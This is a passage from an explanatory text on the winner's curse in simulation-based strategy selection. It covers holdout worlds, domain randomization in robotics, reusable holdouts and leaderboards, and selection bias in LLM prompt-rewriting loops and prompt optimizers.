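A simpler approach is to calculate intervals wide enough to cover the real performance of all 1,000 rules at once with 95 percent probability. The winner's interval is then valid whichever rule wins, but it extends about 40 points either side of 146. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid method, which uses the cut-off curve but keeps the result within a slightly wider version of this interval.

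Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, narrow the margin by focusing on candidates that could plausibly have won. A rule that scored 90 had no real chance of winning, so it should add almost nothing to the correction. If only 20 of the planner's rules came close to winning, the margin would fall from about 40 points to roughly 30. The method also works when the candidates' errors are correlated, as with trading strategies tested on the same prices.

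### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

These methods compare separate candidates, but an analyst who tunes a continuous setting, such as how far to open a gate, has no list of candidates to count. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derived a correction for this case, the *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. It extends the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula that penalizes a statistical model for each coefficient it fits.

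Suppose each simulated year has its own ideal gate setting, and the planner loses points equal to the square of the distance between her setting and the ideal one. If the ideal settings have variance v across n simulated years, the best single setting for those years is the average of their ideals, and it loses v × (1 − 1/n) points a year on average. In new years, the same setting loses an average of v × (1 + 1/n), because the planner's average is slightly off. The simulated score is therefore too high by 2v/n. With a variance of 25 and 100 years, that is half a point. Tuning 20 independent settings of this kind would raise it to 10 points.

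For other smooth scores with one setting, the approximate overstatement is

variance of the slope / (curvature × n)

The slope is how fast one year's score changes as the planner moves the setting, and its variance is across years. The curvature is how sharply the average score falls away from its peak. In the example, the slope has a variance of 4v and the curvature is 2, which again gives 2v/n. The planner can estimate both the variance and the curvature from the years she has already simulated, so she avoids repeating the search, which cross-validation would require.

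The formula relies on small changes in a setting causing small, smooth changes in the score. It does not apply to a choice among 1,000 unrelated release rules, and it is unreliable where the score jumps suddenly, such as near the water level at which a dam overflows. Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, it does not correct for simulator error.

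## Holdout worlds

Unlike an investment firm, the planner can simulate new worlds after choosing a rule. She can run the rule in these worlds, which had no influence on her choice, and use the new score as her forecast.

A *holdout world* is a simulated world used only to score the strategy, not to design or choose it. If the planner studied a flood year while writing her rules, that year can't be a holdout, even if it never counted towards a score. If a poor holdout score makes her switch to another rule, that holdout becomes a selection world.

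### What a fresh score measures

Write S(i, w) for the result of strategy i in world w, and let "top" again be the strategy with the highest selection score. After the selection, the planner draws a new world w′ independently of everything that influenced her choice. By then "top" is one particular rule, say the 417th on her list, and w′ has nothing to do with its having won. Therefore

E[S(top, w′) | selection results] = M(top)

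where M(i) is the average result of strategy i over all the worlds she could have drawn as w′. This holds for any number of candidates, any distribution of errors and any method of choosing. Unlike shrinkage or the deflated Sharpe ratio, it requires no estimate of s and no count of N.

But M(top) can still differ from J(top), the rule's real performance. If every holdout world uses the same leak rate and equations as the selection worlds, any error in them remains in M and still tends to inflate the winner's score. A fresh score removes only the selection bias that comes from whatever the planner redrew.

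She can choose how much of the world to change. The mildest holdout changes only random events such as the weather, and keeps the same simulator and leak rate. A stricter one also changes parameters, for example by drawing a new leak rate from the range that measurements allow. An even stricter one uses a differently built simulator, such as another team's river model with its own equations for turning rain into flow. The strictest test is a real-world trial, which serves the same purpose as a holdout world.

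Robotics engineers, who call a strategy a *policy*, make similar distinctions. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish wrong parameter values, such as an inaccurate friction coefficient, from wrong models. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, and few model the drop in a battery's voltage under load. No friction coefficient corrects these omissions, so a holdout world that changes only the parameters will have the same omissions.

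### Splitting the overstatement

In the planner's detailed simulator, the error in each score had a variance of 4, and all of it came from random events. Suppose instead that random events contribute a variance of 2, and wrong parameters and wrong structure contribute 1 each. All three errors differ between rules, because a wrong leak rate or a wrong equation helps some rules and hurts others. She again gives 1,000 candidate rules one run each, and the winner's score averages 7.25.

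Real performance also has a variance of 1. The bell-curve error from random events has a variance of 2, so it behaves like the sum of two independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Each score is therefore the sum of five independent parts with equal variance. One is real performance, two come from random events, one from parameters and one from structure. The planner's choice depends only on their sum, so on average each part contributes 7.25/5 = 1.45 to the winner's score. In general, a part with variance v contributes a fraction v/σ² of the winner's excess.

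A holdout replaces some of these parts with new draws, which average zero.

| World in which the planner scores the winner | Parts that remain from the selection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection world | All five | 7.25 |
| New random events | Real performance, parameters, structure | 4.35 |
| New random events and parameters | Real performance, structure | 2.90 |
| Simulator with unrelated structural errors | Real performance | 1.45 |
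| Reality | Real performance | 1.45 |

With new weather and new parameters, the forecast is still twice the real performance. It would be no better after a million such runs.

The last two reductions also depend on favourable assumptions. New parameters remove the parameter error only if the planner draws them from a range centred on the true values. If her measurements put the whole range too high, every holdout world contains part of that error. A second simulator helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. Two river models built by different teams may use the same rainfall records or textbook equation. If their structural errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner averages about 2.2 in the second model instead of 1.45.

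### Domain randomization

Varying the parameters also helps during selection. *Domain randomization*, a common technique in robotics, draws a new simulator at random for each training episode instead of using a fixed one, varying mass, friction, sensor noise and so on. This improves the choice of strategy, whereas a holdout only measures how well the chosen strategy performs. If the planner tested each rule under ten independently drawn sets of parameters, she would cut the variance of its parameter error from 1 to 0.1.

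*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated drone that balances a pole. One was trained with fixed parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 percent. The policy trained with varied parameters scored lower during training, 398 points against 428, but higher on 1,000 new episodes with randomized parameters, 643 against 440. The training scores were not a fair comparison because they came from different conditions, but someone who used them to choose would have picked the weaker policy.

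A policy trained with randomization can perform in the target setting if the randomized range covers the true dynamics, according to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025). A wider range is more likely to cover them, but *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it also makes learning harder and may produce more conservative policies.

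*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses an alternative, fitting the parameter range to records from the real system. This concentrates training on plausible parameters, but the engineer can't then use the same records as an independent test of the policy.

### Simulation optimization bias

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) was an early attempt to build a holdout into robot training. It defines the *simulation optimization bias* as the average top score over n sampled worlds, minus the best policy's average over all worlds in the distribution. This is the global winner's curse of Berman and colleagues, with an average over all simulated worlds in place of real performance. The paper also defines an *optimality gap*, the candidate's regret over all worlds in the distribution.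 The sum of the two is the amount by which the top score overstates, on average, the candidate's performance over the whole distribution.

Nobody can compute the optimality gap exactly, because nobody knows the best policy. Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates an upper limit for it:

1. Draw a few simulators with random parameters and train a candidate policy on them. Muratore and colleagues started with five.
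2. Draw a new set of simulators and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times, each time with a new set.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference trained, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. Record how far the reference beats the candidate.
4. If the candidate wins in some simulator, look for another reference policy that beats it there. If none does, record a gap of zero.
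5. Resample the recorded gaps 1,000 times, with repetition, to find how much their average varies by luck. Use this to calculate an upper 95 percent confidence bound on the average gap.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again with a new candidate.

The comparison deliberately favours the reference policies. The simulators in step 3 are holdout worlds for the candidate but training worlds for the references, which inflates the references' scores. If training always found the best policy for its worlds, the estimated gap would on average exceed the true gap by the simulation optimization bias, making the estimate conservative. In practice, training sometimes produces a mediocre policy, and weak references can make a bad candidate look good.

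The stopping rule adds a smaller risk. If ten bad candidates each had a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40 percent of the time.

#### The catapult

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person who will be shot straight up from a catapult, on Venus with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise on Mars. The person wants to fly as low as possible and can choose only how far to stretch the spring. The planets differ in gravity and in the properties of the spring. Even the best setting gives an average height of about 30 metres.

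The researchers drew 30 random worlds, found the best setting for them and added a small random error to imitate an imperfect optimizer. Shots with this setting averaged 4.23 metres higher than shots with the setting that is best overall, while the estimated gap was 4.97 metres. The difference of 0.74 metres is close to the simulation optimization bias, which they put at 0.91 metres. In theory the two should match on average, but the results came from only 100 repetitions. With the parameters they list, the error added to the setting accounts for about 3.6 of the 4.23 metres by itself, so most of that gap is not due to the small number of worlds.

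#### The robot trials

They also tested policies on two physical machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 trials on the ball-balancer and 10 on the cart-pole, with no further training. Policies trained on a single model had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the machines they succeeded in two ball-balancer trials and no cart-pole trials. Policies trained with domain randomization succeeded in most cases.

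These results are stronger evidence for randomized training than for the holdout check. The successful policies included some from EPOpt, a method that randomizes the simulator but doesn't train reference policies. The trials therefore can't separate the benefit of SPOTA's stopping rule from the benefit of randomized training.

SPOTA's guarantee covers only worlds with new parameters drawn from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure a real machine belongs to that distribution. All the policies had a larger gap between simulation and reality on the cart-pole, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from the model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

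### Holdout simulators in recent robotics

More recent studies have tested policies in simulators built on different physics software. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies that make a humanoid robot imitate 14 recorded movements. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot's average body position was ever more than half a metre off. The table gives success rates for policies trained in one physics engine and tested in four.

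| Trained in | IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every policy did well in its own engine, but most did badly elsewhere. The results also depend heavily on which engine is held out. A Genesis policy looks fairly reliable in IsaacSim but almost useless in IsaacGym, so a single held-out simulator provides only one data point on how a policy performs outside its own engine.

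Lei and colleagues then trained policies in all three engines at once, which raised success in MuJoCo to about 56 percent. They emphasize the gain of 52.8 percentage points over training in IsaacSim, but that was the weakest of the three starting points. The gain over IsaacGym alone was only 6.4 points. For one movement, success in MuJoCo stayed at 10 percent when they randomized the parameters within a single engine. It was also 10 percent after training in two engines, but 100 percent after training in three. They state that their policies worked on a real robot without further training, but they don't give the number of trials.

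In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied simulators made from neural networks trained to predict a four-legged robot's next movement. Several policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes. In a separately built physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The networks had learned from 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall, so they had no examples from which to predict one. Singh used no real robot, so the result shows only that the simulators disagree. However, a policy from the original developers walked well in the physics model, so walking there was possible.

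Singh's audit also shows how holdout worlds differ from held-out data. Singh adjusted 18 copies of a published simulator to match the physics model more closely. All 18 predicted held-out recordings better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. The recordings came from a competent policy, while a policy in training reaches situations that no recording covers.

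Changing the simulator doesn't always cause a large drop in performance. *UniLab* (2026) reports that when policies for a dance, a shuttle run and a wall flip were moved to a second physics engine, their average error in joint position stayed within 2 centimetres of its level in the first. The swap alone can't show whether these policies are robust or the two engines share most of their assumptions.

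### From simulators to real robots

Researchers still disagree about how far a simulated holdout can replace a real trial. *H2RBench* (2026) compared four training methods on four tasks and found that simulated success strongly predicted real success, with overall fidelity scores of 0.97 and 0.89 in two settings. But *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine robot models on six tasks and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58. Agreement was worst on tasks that need precise alignment, such as inserting tubes.

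*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) comes closest to the planner's problem. Khor and Weng took 13 policies for a humanoid robot from late in training, after the training score had levelled off, and measured each one on the real robot. The ranking by training score correlated negatively with the real ranking. The ranking from a second simulator did slightly better, but its correlation stayed below 0.25. A pessimistic adjustment to the second simulator's results raised the correlation to 0.55 at its best setting, but they could identify that setting only by using the real results.

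How similar the candidates were may explain much of this disagreement. Khor and Weng compared versions of one policy at similar stages of training, while *H2RBench* compared different training methods. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which also found strong correlations, limits its claim to cases where one policy is substantially better than another. Simulators can probably rule out bad candidates more reliably than they can rank the best ones, which are often close in performance after a wide search.

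A simulator can also rank policies well but predict their success rates badly, or the reverse. In the dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that always succeeded in reality succeeded only 34 percent of the time in simulation, yet the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.88, though across only three policies. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), two policies succeeded 31 and 39 percent of the time in simulation, and 40 and 35 percent in reality. The rates are close, but the order is reversed. The reversal may be due to chance, because confirming a real difference of 5 points would take about 750 trials of each policy.

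Some gains from an automated search carry over to the real world. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) describes software agents that repeatedly revise robot policies. The agents raised average success on four tasks from 53 to 64 percent in simulation and from 51 to 68 percent on real robots. However, the real robots were not a strict holdout, because the policies also trained on real data and the agents received feedback from real trials.

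### What a holdout costs

When a simulator can easily generate new worlds, withholding some of them lowers the winner's real performance very little, because only the winner needs a holdout score. Suppose the planner has 1,000 runs and 100 candidates, and every run has new weather and new parameters. With ten runs for each candidate, the winner's real performance averages 1.65. If she uses nine for each and saves the other 100 runs for scoring the winner, it averages 1.64.

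SPOTA needs much more simulation because it trains 20 reference policies for each candidate to estimate regret. At the settings Muratore and colleagues used, only a fifth of the simulated experience trains the policy that the engineer will deploy. An engineer who only wants to forecast the candidate's performance over the sampled worlds needs no reference policies.

Differently built simulators are scarce, so withholding one is a greater loss. Suppose the planner has two, with unrelated structural errors. If she divides each candidate's ten runs between them, the errors partly cancel and the winner's real performance averages 1.87, but its score averages 3.36 and she has no simulator left to check it. If she selects in one and holds out the other, real performance drops to 1.65, but the holdout forecast is right on average. Lei and colleagues faced the same choice when they kept MuJoCo out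 of training. The planner should select with both simulators if she will adopt the winner whatever its score. The unbiased forecast may be worth the lower performance if someone will rely on it or if the utility might keep its present rule.

An unbiased score can still be too noisy to base a decision on. A single holdout run with new weather and parameters has an error with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. Suppose the utility's present rule is worth exactly 2.0 in the simulator and the new rule's long-run average there is 2.5. One holdout run would rank them correctly only 61 percent of the time. Averaging about 33 runs would raise that to 95 percent, but reducing the structural error would require more simulators or real trials.

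Real trials are noisy too. If a robot succeeds half the time, the 95 percent margin of error after 20 trials is about 22 percentage points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a way to combine real and simulated trials to get a valid confidence interval for real performance. For an interval of similar width, this method still needs 75 to 80 percent as many real trials as testing on hardware alone.

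## What happens when the same holdout is used again

Suppose the planner tests the 20 highest-scoring of her 1,000 release rules on a single holdout of 100 new simulated years. The errors in the new scores are independent across rules and again have a standard deviation of 10 points. She then adopts the rule with the highest holdout score.

The real performance of the 20 finalists averages about 117. The winner's holdout score averages about 140, but its real performance averages only about 125. The holdout score is 15 points too high because the planner used the holdout to choose, which made it a second set of selection worlds. She still chose better than she would have by taking the rule with the highest original score, whose real performance is only 123. She can get an unbiased forecast by running the chosen finalist through another 100 new years.

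Separately built simulators and exam questions with known answers are harder to replace than simulated weather, so people tend to use the same holdout for many decisions.

### Building on earlier answers

The planner fixed her list of finalists before she saw any holdout score. Reuse is *adaptive* when earlier holdout scores influence which candidates are tested next, and the overstatement can then grow much faster.

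*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an example from machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit lists of predicted answers and a public leaderboard shows how well each list matches a hidden one. Suppose the hidden list has 4,000 yes-or-no answers, and a contestant submits 500 lists of random guesses. The luckiest list scores about 52.4 percent on average. If she instead submits the majority answer to each question from all the lists that scored above 50 percent, the combined list scores about 58 percent, but it would still be right only half the time on any other questions.

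After k submissions scored against n hidden answers, the best score overstates performance by an amount that grows like √(log k / n) if you keep the list that scores best by luck, or like √(k / n) if you combine the lists by voting.

An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label. The measurements and labels were all random, so nothing could predict the labels better than chance. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on both the training set and the holdout. The holdout score was too high because the analyst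 had already used the holdout to choose the measurements.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst has full access to the training set, which corresponds to the planner's selection worlds. For each candidate she submits, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
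2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, report the training average. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout average with some random noise added, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

An analyst whose candidates don't overfit learns only that the two averages are close. The idea of adding noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's record. The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single holdout example, so the analyst cannot fit her next candidate to the holdout's peculiarities.

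Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true average until the analyst has submitted B candidates whose training averages are off by more than τ/2. The total number of candidates can grow exponentially with the holdout's size. The proof assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the analyst sees the holdout only through the algorithm, and that the holdout examples are independent draws from the setting of interest.

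With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee requires about 17 million holdout examples for 1,000 candidates, a budget of ten and an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. In practice, far fewer may be enough. Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with 10,000 holdout examples and looser settings than the proof requires, and the algorithm prevented the overfitting. When they made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

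A second algorithm, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a candidate has failed a check on the holdout, and it stops after B failures. Over m questions, it can produce at most about m^B different sequences of answers, which limits how much the analyst can learn about the holdout.

### The Ladder

A competition needs less than this, because a leaderboard only has to show each contestant's best result so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses the error rate on the hidden answers, so lower is better:

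1. Compute the error rate of the new submission.
2. If it is lower than the contestant's published best by more than a fixed step, publish the new error rate, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

The contestant in the voting example would learn almost nothing this way. Only about seven of 500 random lists would set a new record, even if any improvement counted, so she couldn't tell which of the others were slightly better than chance.

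The theorem shows that, with a suitable step, the gap between the published best and the true error rate of the best submission so far is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) throughout the competition, however the contestant chooses her submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(log k / n). As with the reusable holdout, the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 hidden answers and 500 submissions, it allows a gap of more than 20 percentage points, although the Ladder did far better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack.

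The best step size is hard to know in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic. When they tried it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, the ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but not that it was needed.

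The result also suggests why reusing a holdout is sometimes harmless. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts are in effect already following the Ladder if they use the holdout only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best.

Running one Ladder per contestant assumes that each contestant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

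### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A company that can privately test many versions of a model has an advantage like that of a contestant with many accounts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers combined records of about two million such comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

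"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let a few providers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the Arena in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would exceed the true value by about two standard errors on average. Votes cast after the best variant is chosen work like a fresh holdout, so this excess would shrink if they outweighed the earlier votes. But if a variant won because it suits Arena voters specifically, new votes from the same voters would not reveal that.

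Private testing also gives a provider more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 percent. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A provider can therefore fit its models to the Arena as well as choose among them.

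"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to a stated number of variants at a time, such as three. Publishing all the scores would at least let readers count the candidates and correct for the selection.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They say the differences continued after the organisers promised, in a policy published in December 2024, to sample models consistently.

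### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Automated searches can reuse a test set hundreds of times without anyone looking at the results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own task instruction. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a fixed selection set of questions and kept the best version if it beat the current one, a rule Hu and Tang call *greedy*. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions the loop never used.

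Most rewrites made things worse. In exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites beat the instruction they would replace. A loop that accepts only apparent improvements therefore strongly favors rewrites whose scores are too high by chance. For example, if a rewrite is truly worse by one standard error, the tests in which it appears to be an improvement overstate its change by 1.53 standard errors on average.

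#### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang wrote down their design and five hypotheses before starting the main study. They used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In TREC the model classifies questions by type, in Banking77 it identifies the purpose of a bank customer's message, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each size of selection set. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

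The table gives the greedy rule's results in percentage points. The gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. The excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Gain, 16 questions | Gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
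| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The first hypothesis was that a larger selection set would produce better instructions. This held for both models on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was well within the noise. The second hypothesis was that a larger set would reduce the excess, and it had the clearest support. The excess fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance.

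The third hypothesis came from exploratory runs on Banking77 in which the loop had made its own instruction worse. With 16 questions, accuracy in the new runs fell by only 0.6 points on average, with four of the eight runs losing accuracy. Selection scores in the new runs rose by 12.5 points, giving a false impression of steady progress.

#### Stricter rules for accepting a change

The last two hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would beat the greedy rule. One of these rules applies shrinkage. If proposed changes have an average real effect m with standard deviation s, and the measured gain has an independent error with standard deviation e, the shrunk estimate is positive only when

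measured gain > −m × e²/s²

In an earlier pilot with the smaller model on TREC, the effects of later rewrites averaged −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the error is 10 points, a rewrite must appear to gain almost 19 points before the loop should accept it. With 16 questions, that means three more correct answers. The rule in the study also allowed for errors that the four rewrites share.

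The other rule, *select-then-confirm*, picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.

Neither rule improved results over whole runs. With 16 questions, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points below greedy on average (95 percent interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (interval roughly −4 to 0.8). A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, where it cut the gain from about 14 points to 6 with the smaller model and to 2 with the larger one.

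Hu and Tang found that calibrated thresholds did improve single decisions on fresh questions, so the problem seems to come from reusing the same questions. Suppose the current instruction is really right 60 percent of the time but scored 75 percent on the 16 questions. A rewrite that is right 65 percent of the time will usually score below 75 percent and be rejected. The lucky score already acts as a strict threshold, so a stricter rule may mostly reject real improvements. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It fits their finding that later acceptances overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicts for fresh questions. But they did not isolate the cause, and rewrites can inherit some of the current instruction's luck. Drawing new questions every round did not improve the final instruction either, though they tried this in only one setting with three runs.

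A more accurate score therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice. On Banking77, the loop with 256 questions measured its progress much more accurately than the loop with 16, but its final instruction was no better.

The study was limited to small models and to loops that changed only written instructions. Hu and Tang also wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished, which they list among their departures from the plan.

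### Prompt optimizers

The same overstatement appears in published software. GEPA is a *prompt optimizer*, a program that searches for better instructions for a language model. It keeps many candidate instructions and returns the one with the highest score on a validation set, which it reuses throughout the search. Hu and Tang ran it with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 16 validation questions. They allowed 1,000 evaluations, each of which tested one instruction on one question.

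| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points, but the held-out gains were about the same as with 16 questions. A budget of 1,000 evaluations allowed only about a tenth as many attempts at a new instruction with the larger set. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 candidates with the small set and 9 with the large one, and the held-out gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively. The small set made each comparison less reliable but allowed a wider search, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

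MIPROv2 is an optimizer that chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, so a smaller validation set added noise without letting it search more widely to compensate. On TREC, its held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 validation questions and 11.4 points with 256, which required sixteen times as much evaluation.

These results concern the scores that the optimizers use internally. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so these results don't show that those gains are inflated.

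### Audit sets

An *audit set* is a small holdout that the search never uses. Hu and Tang used one to score only the starting instruction and the instruction in use after 19 rounds. With 64 questions, that takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions runs on its candidates.

They compared this with two estimates that need no extra evaluations: the loop's own report and a version of it that shrinks each accepted gain. The table shows each estimate's average error (bias) and typical error (root-mean-square), in points.

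| Estimate of the gain | Bias, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

For loops with 16 selection questions, the 64-question audit cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. These loops' real gains averaged only 6.2 points, so one audit is often not enough to tell a useful improvement from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. For loops with 256 selection questions, the loop's own report was slightly too high on average but had a smaller typical error than the 64-question audit.

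Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but it was still off by as much as 8.5 points in individual settings. The current instruction's accumulated luck affects all the scores in a round together, so comparing the new versions with one another does not reveal it.

An engineer who restarts the loop after each poor audit result and reports the first good one is also using the audit set for selection.

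### Averaging over many splits

A team with a single pool of test questions can divide it in many different ways and average the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method of this kind called SIREN. The tuning must finish first, leaving a fixed shortlist of prompts, and the test questions must be separate from those used in tuning. SIREN then works as follows:

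1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and give higher weights to prompts with higher scores.
3. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

A confidence interval then accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the final scores. The proof holds only if the shortlist is fixed and the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top prompt violates the second condition when two prompts are nearly tied. In a simulation of such ties, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 89.8 percent of the time when the top prompt was picked, and at least 93.7 percent of the time with smooth weights.

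Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 language models and two tuning methods. The highest score on the shortlist exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule, so the comparison favours SIREN. They acknowledge that other methods differ from the reference partly because they use different rules for choosing a prompt.

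The weights in these experiments were also almost equal. Each was proportional to the exponential of the prompt's accuracy, so a prompt with 40 percent accuracy got only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30 percent. The reference is therefore close to the performance of a prompt picked at random from the shortlist, and some of the top prompt's apparent excess may be real. A team planning to use the top prompt would learn more by scoring it on new questions.

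## Stress tests

A holdout of 100 new simulated years gives the planner an unbiased estimate of her rule's average score, but it may not contain a year that is dangerous for it. Suppose the rule earns 125 points in an ordinary year and loses 75 points in a year when two large storms arrive within a week, which happens once a century on average. Its true average is 0.99 × 125 − 0.01 × 75, or 123 points. There is a 37 percent chance that 100 randomly drawn years include no double storm, in which case she learns nothing about this weakness.

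A *stress test* is a trial in a world chosen because the strategy is likely to fail there. The planner could simulate 20 years and put a double storm in ten of them. She would soon see that the rule causes floods and could find out why. But the rule would average 25 points over those 20 years, which is useless as a forecast because the average depends on how many double storms she put in.

She can recover the true average if she knows how common each kind of year is in her test and in reality. Double storms are half of her test but only 1 percent of real years, so each one gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Each ordinary year gets a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and the weighted average is 123 again. This is *importance sampling*, the same idea as the weighting in the refugee studies. It requires test worlds drawn with known probabilities, which she usually doesn't have if she picks the worlds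 by hand or uses a program that searches for failures.

### Changing settings and assumptions

The cheapest stress test changes one thing at a time:

1. List the strategy's settings, such as the water level at which the gates open, and the simulator's assumptions, such as the leak rate.
2. Change one of them slightly, leave the rest alone, and score the strategy again.
3. Do this in both directions for every item on the list.
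4. Compare the new scores with the original. If they are close, the strategy is on a *plateau*. If they are much lower, it is on a *spike*.

Suppose the planner's winning rule opens the gates when the reservoir is 80 percent full and scores 146. If the same rule scores 144 at 78 percent and 143 at 82 percent, it is on a plateau. If it scores 121 and 118 at those levels, it is on a spike. Two percent of the reservoir should rarely make that much difference, so luck or a quirk of the simulator probably accounts for much of the 146.

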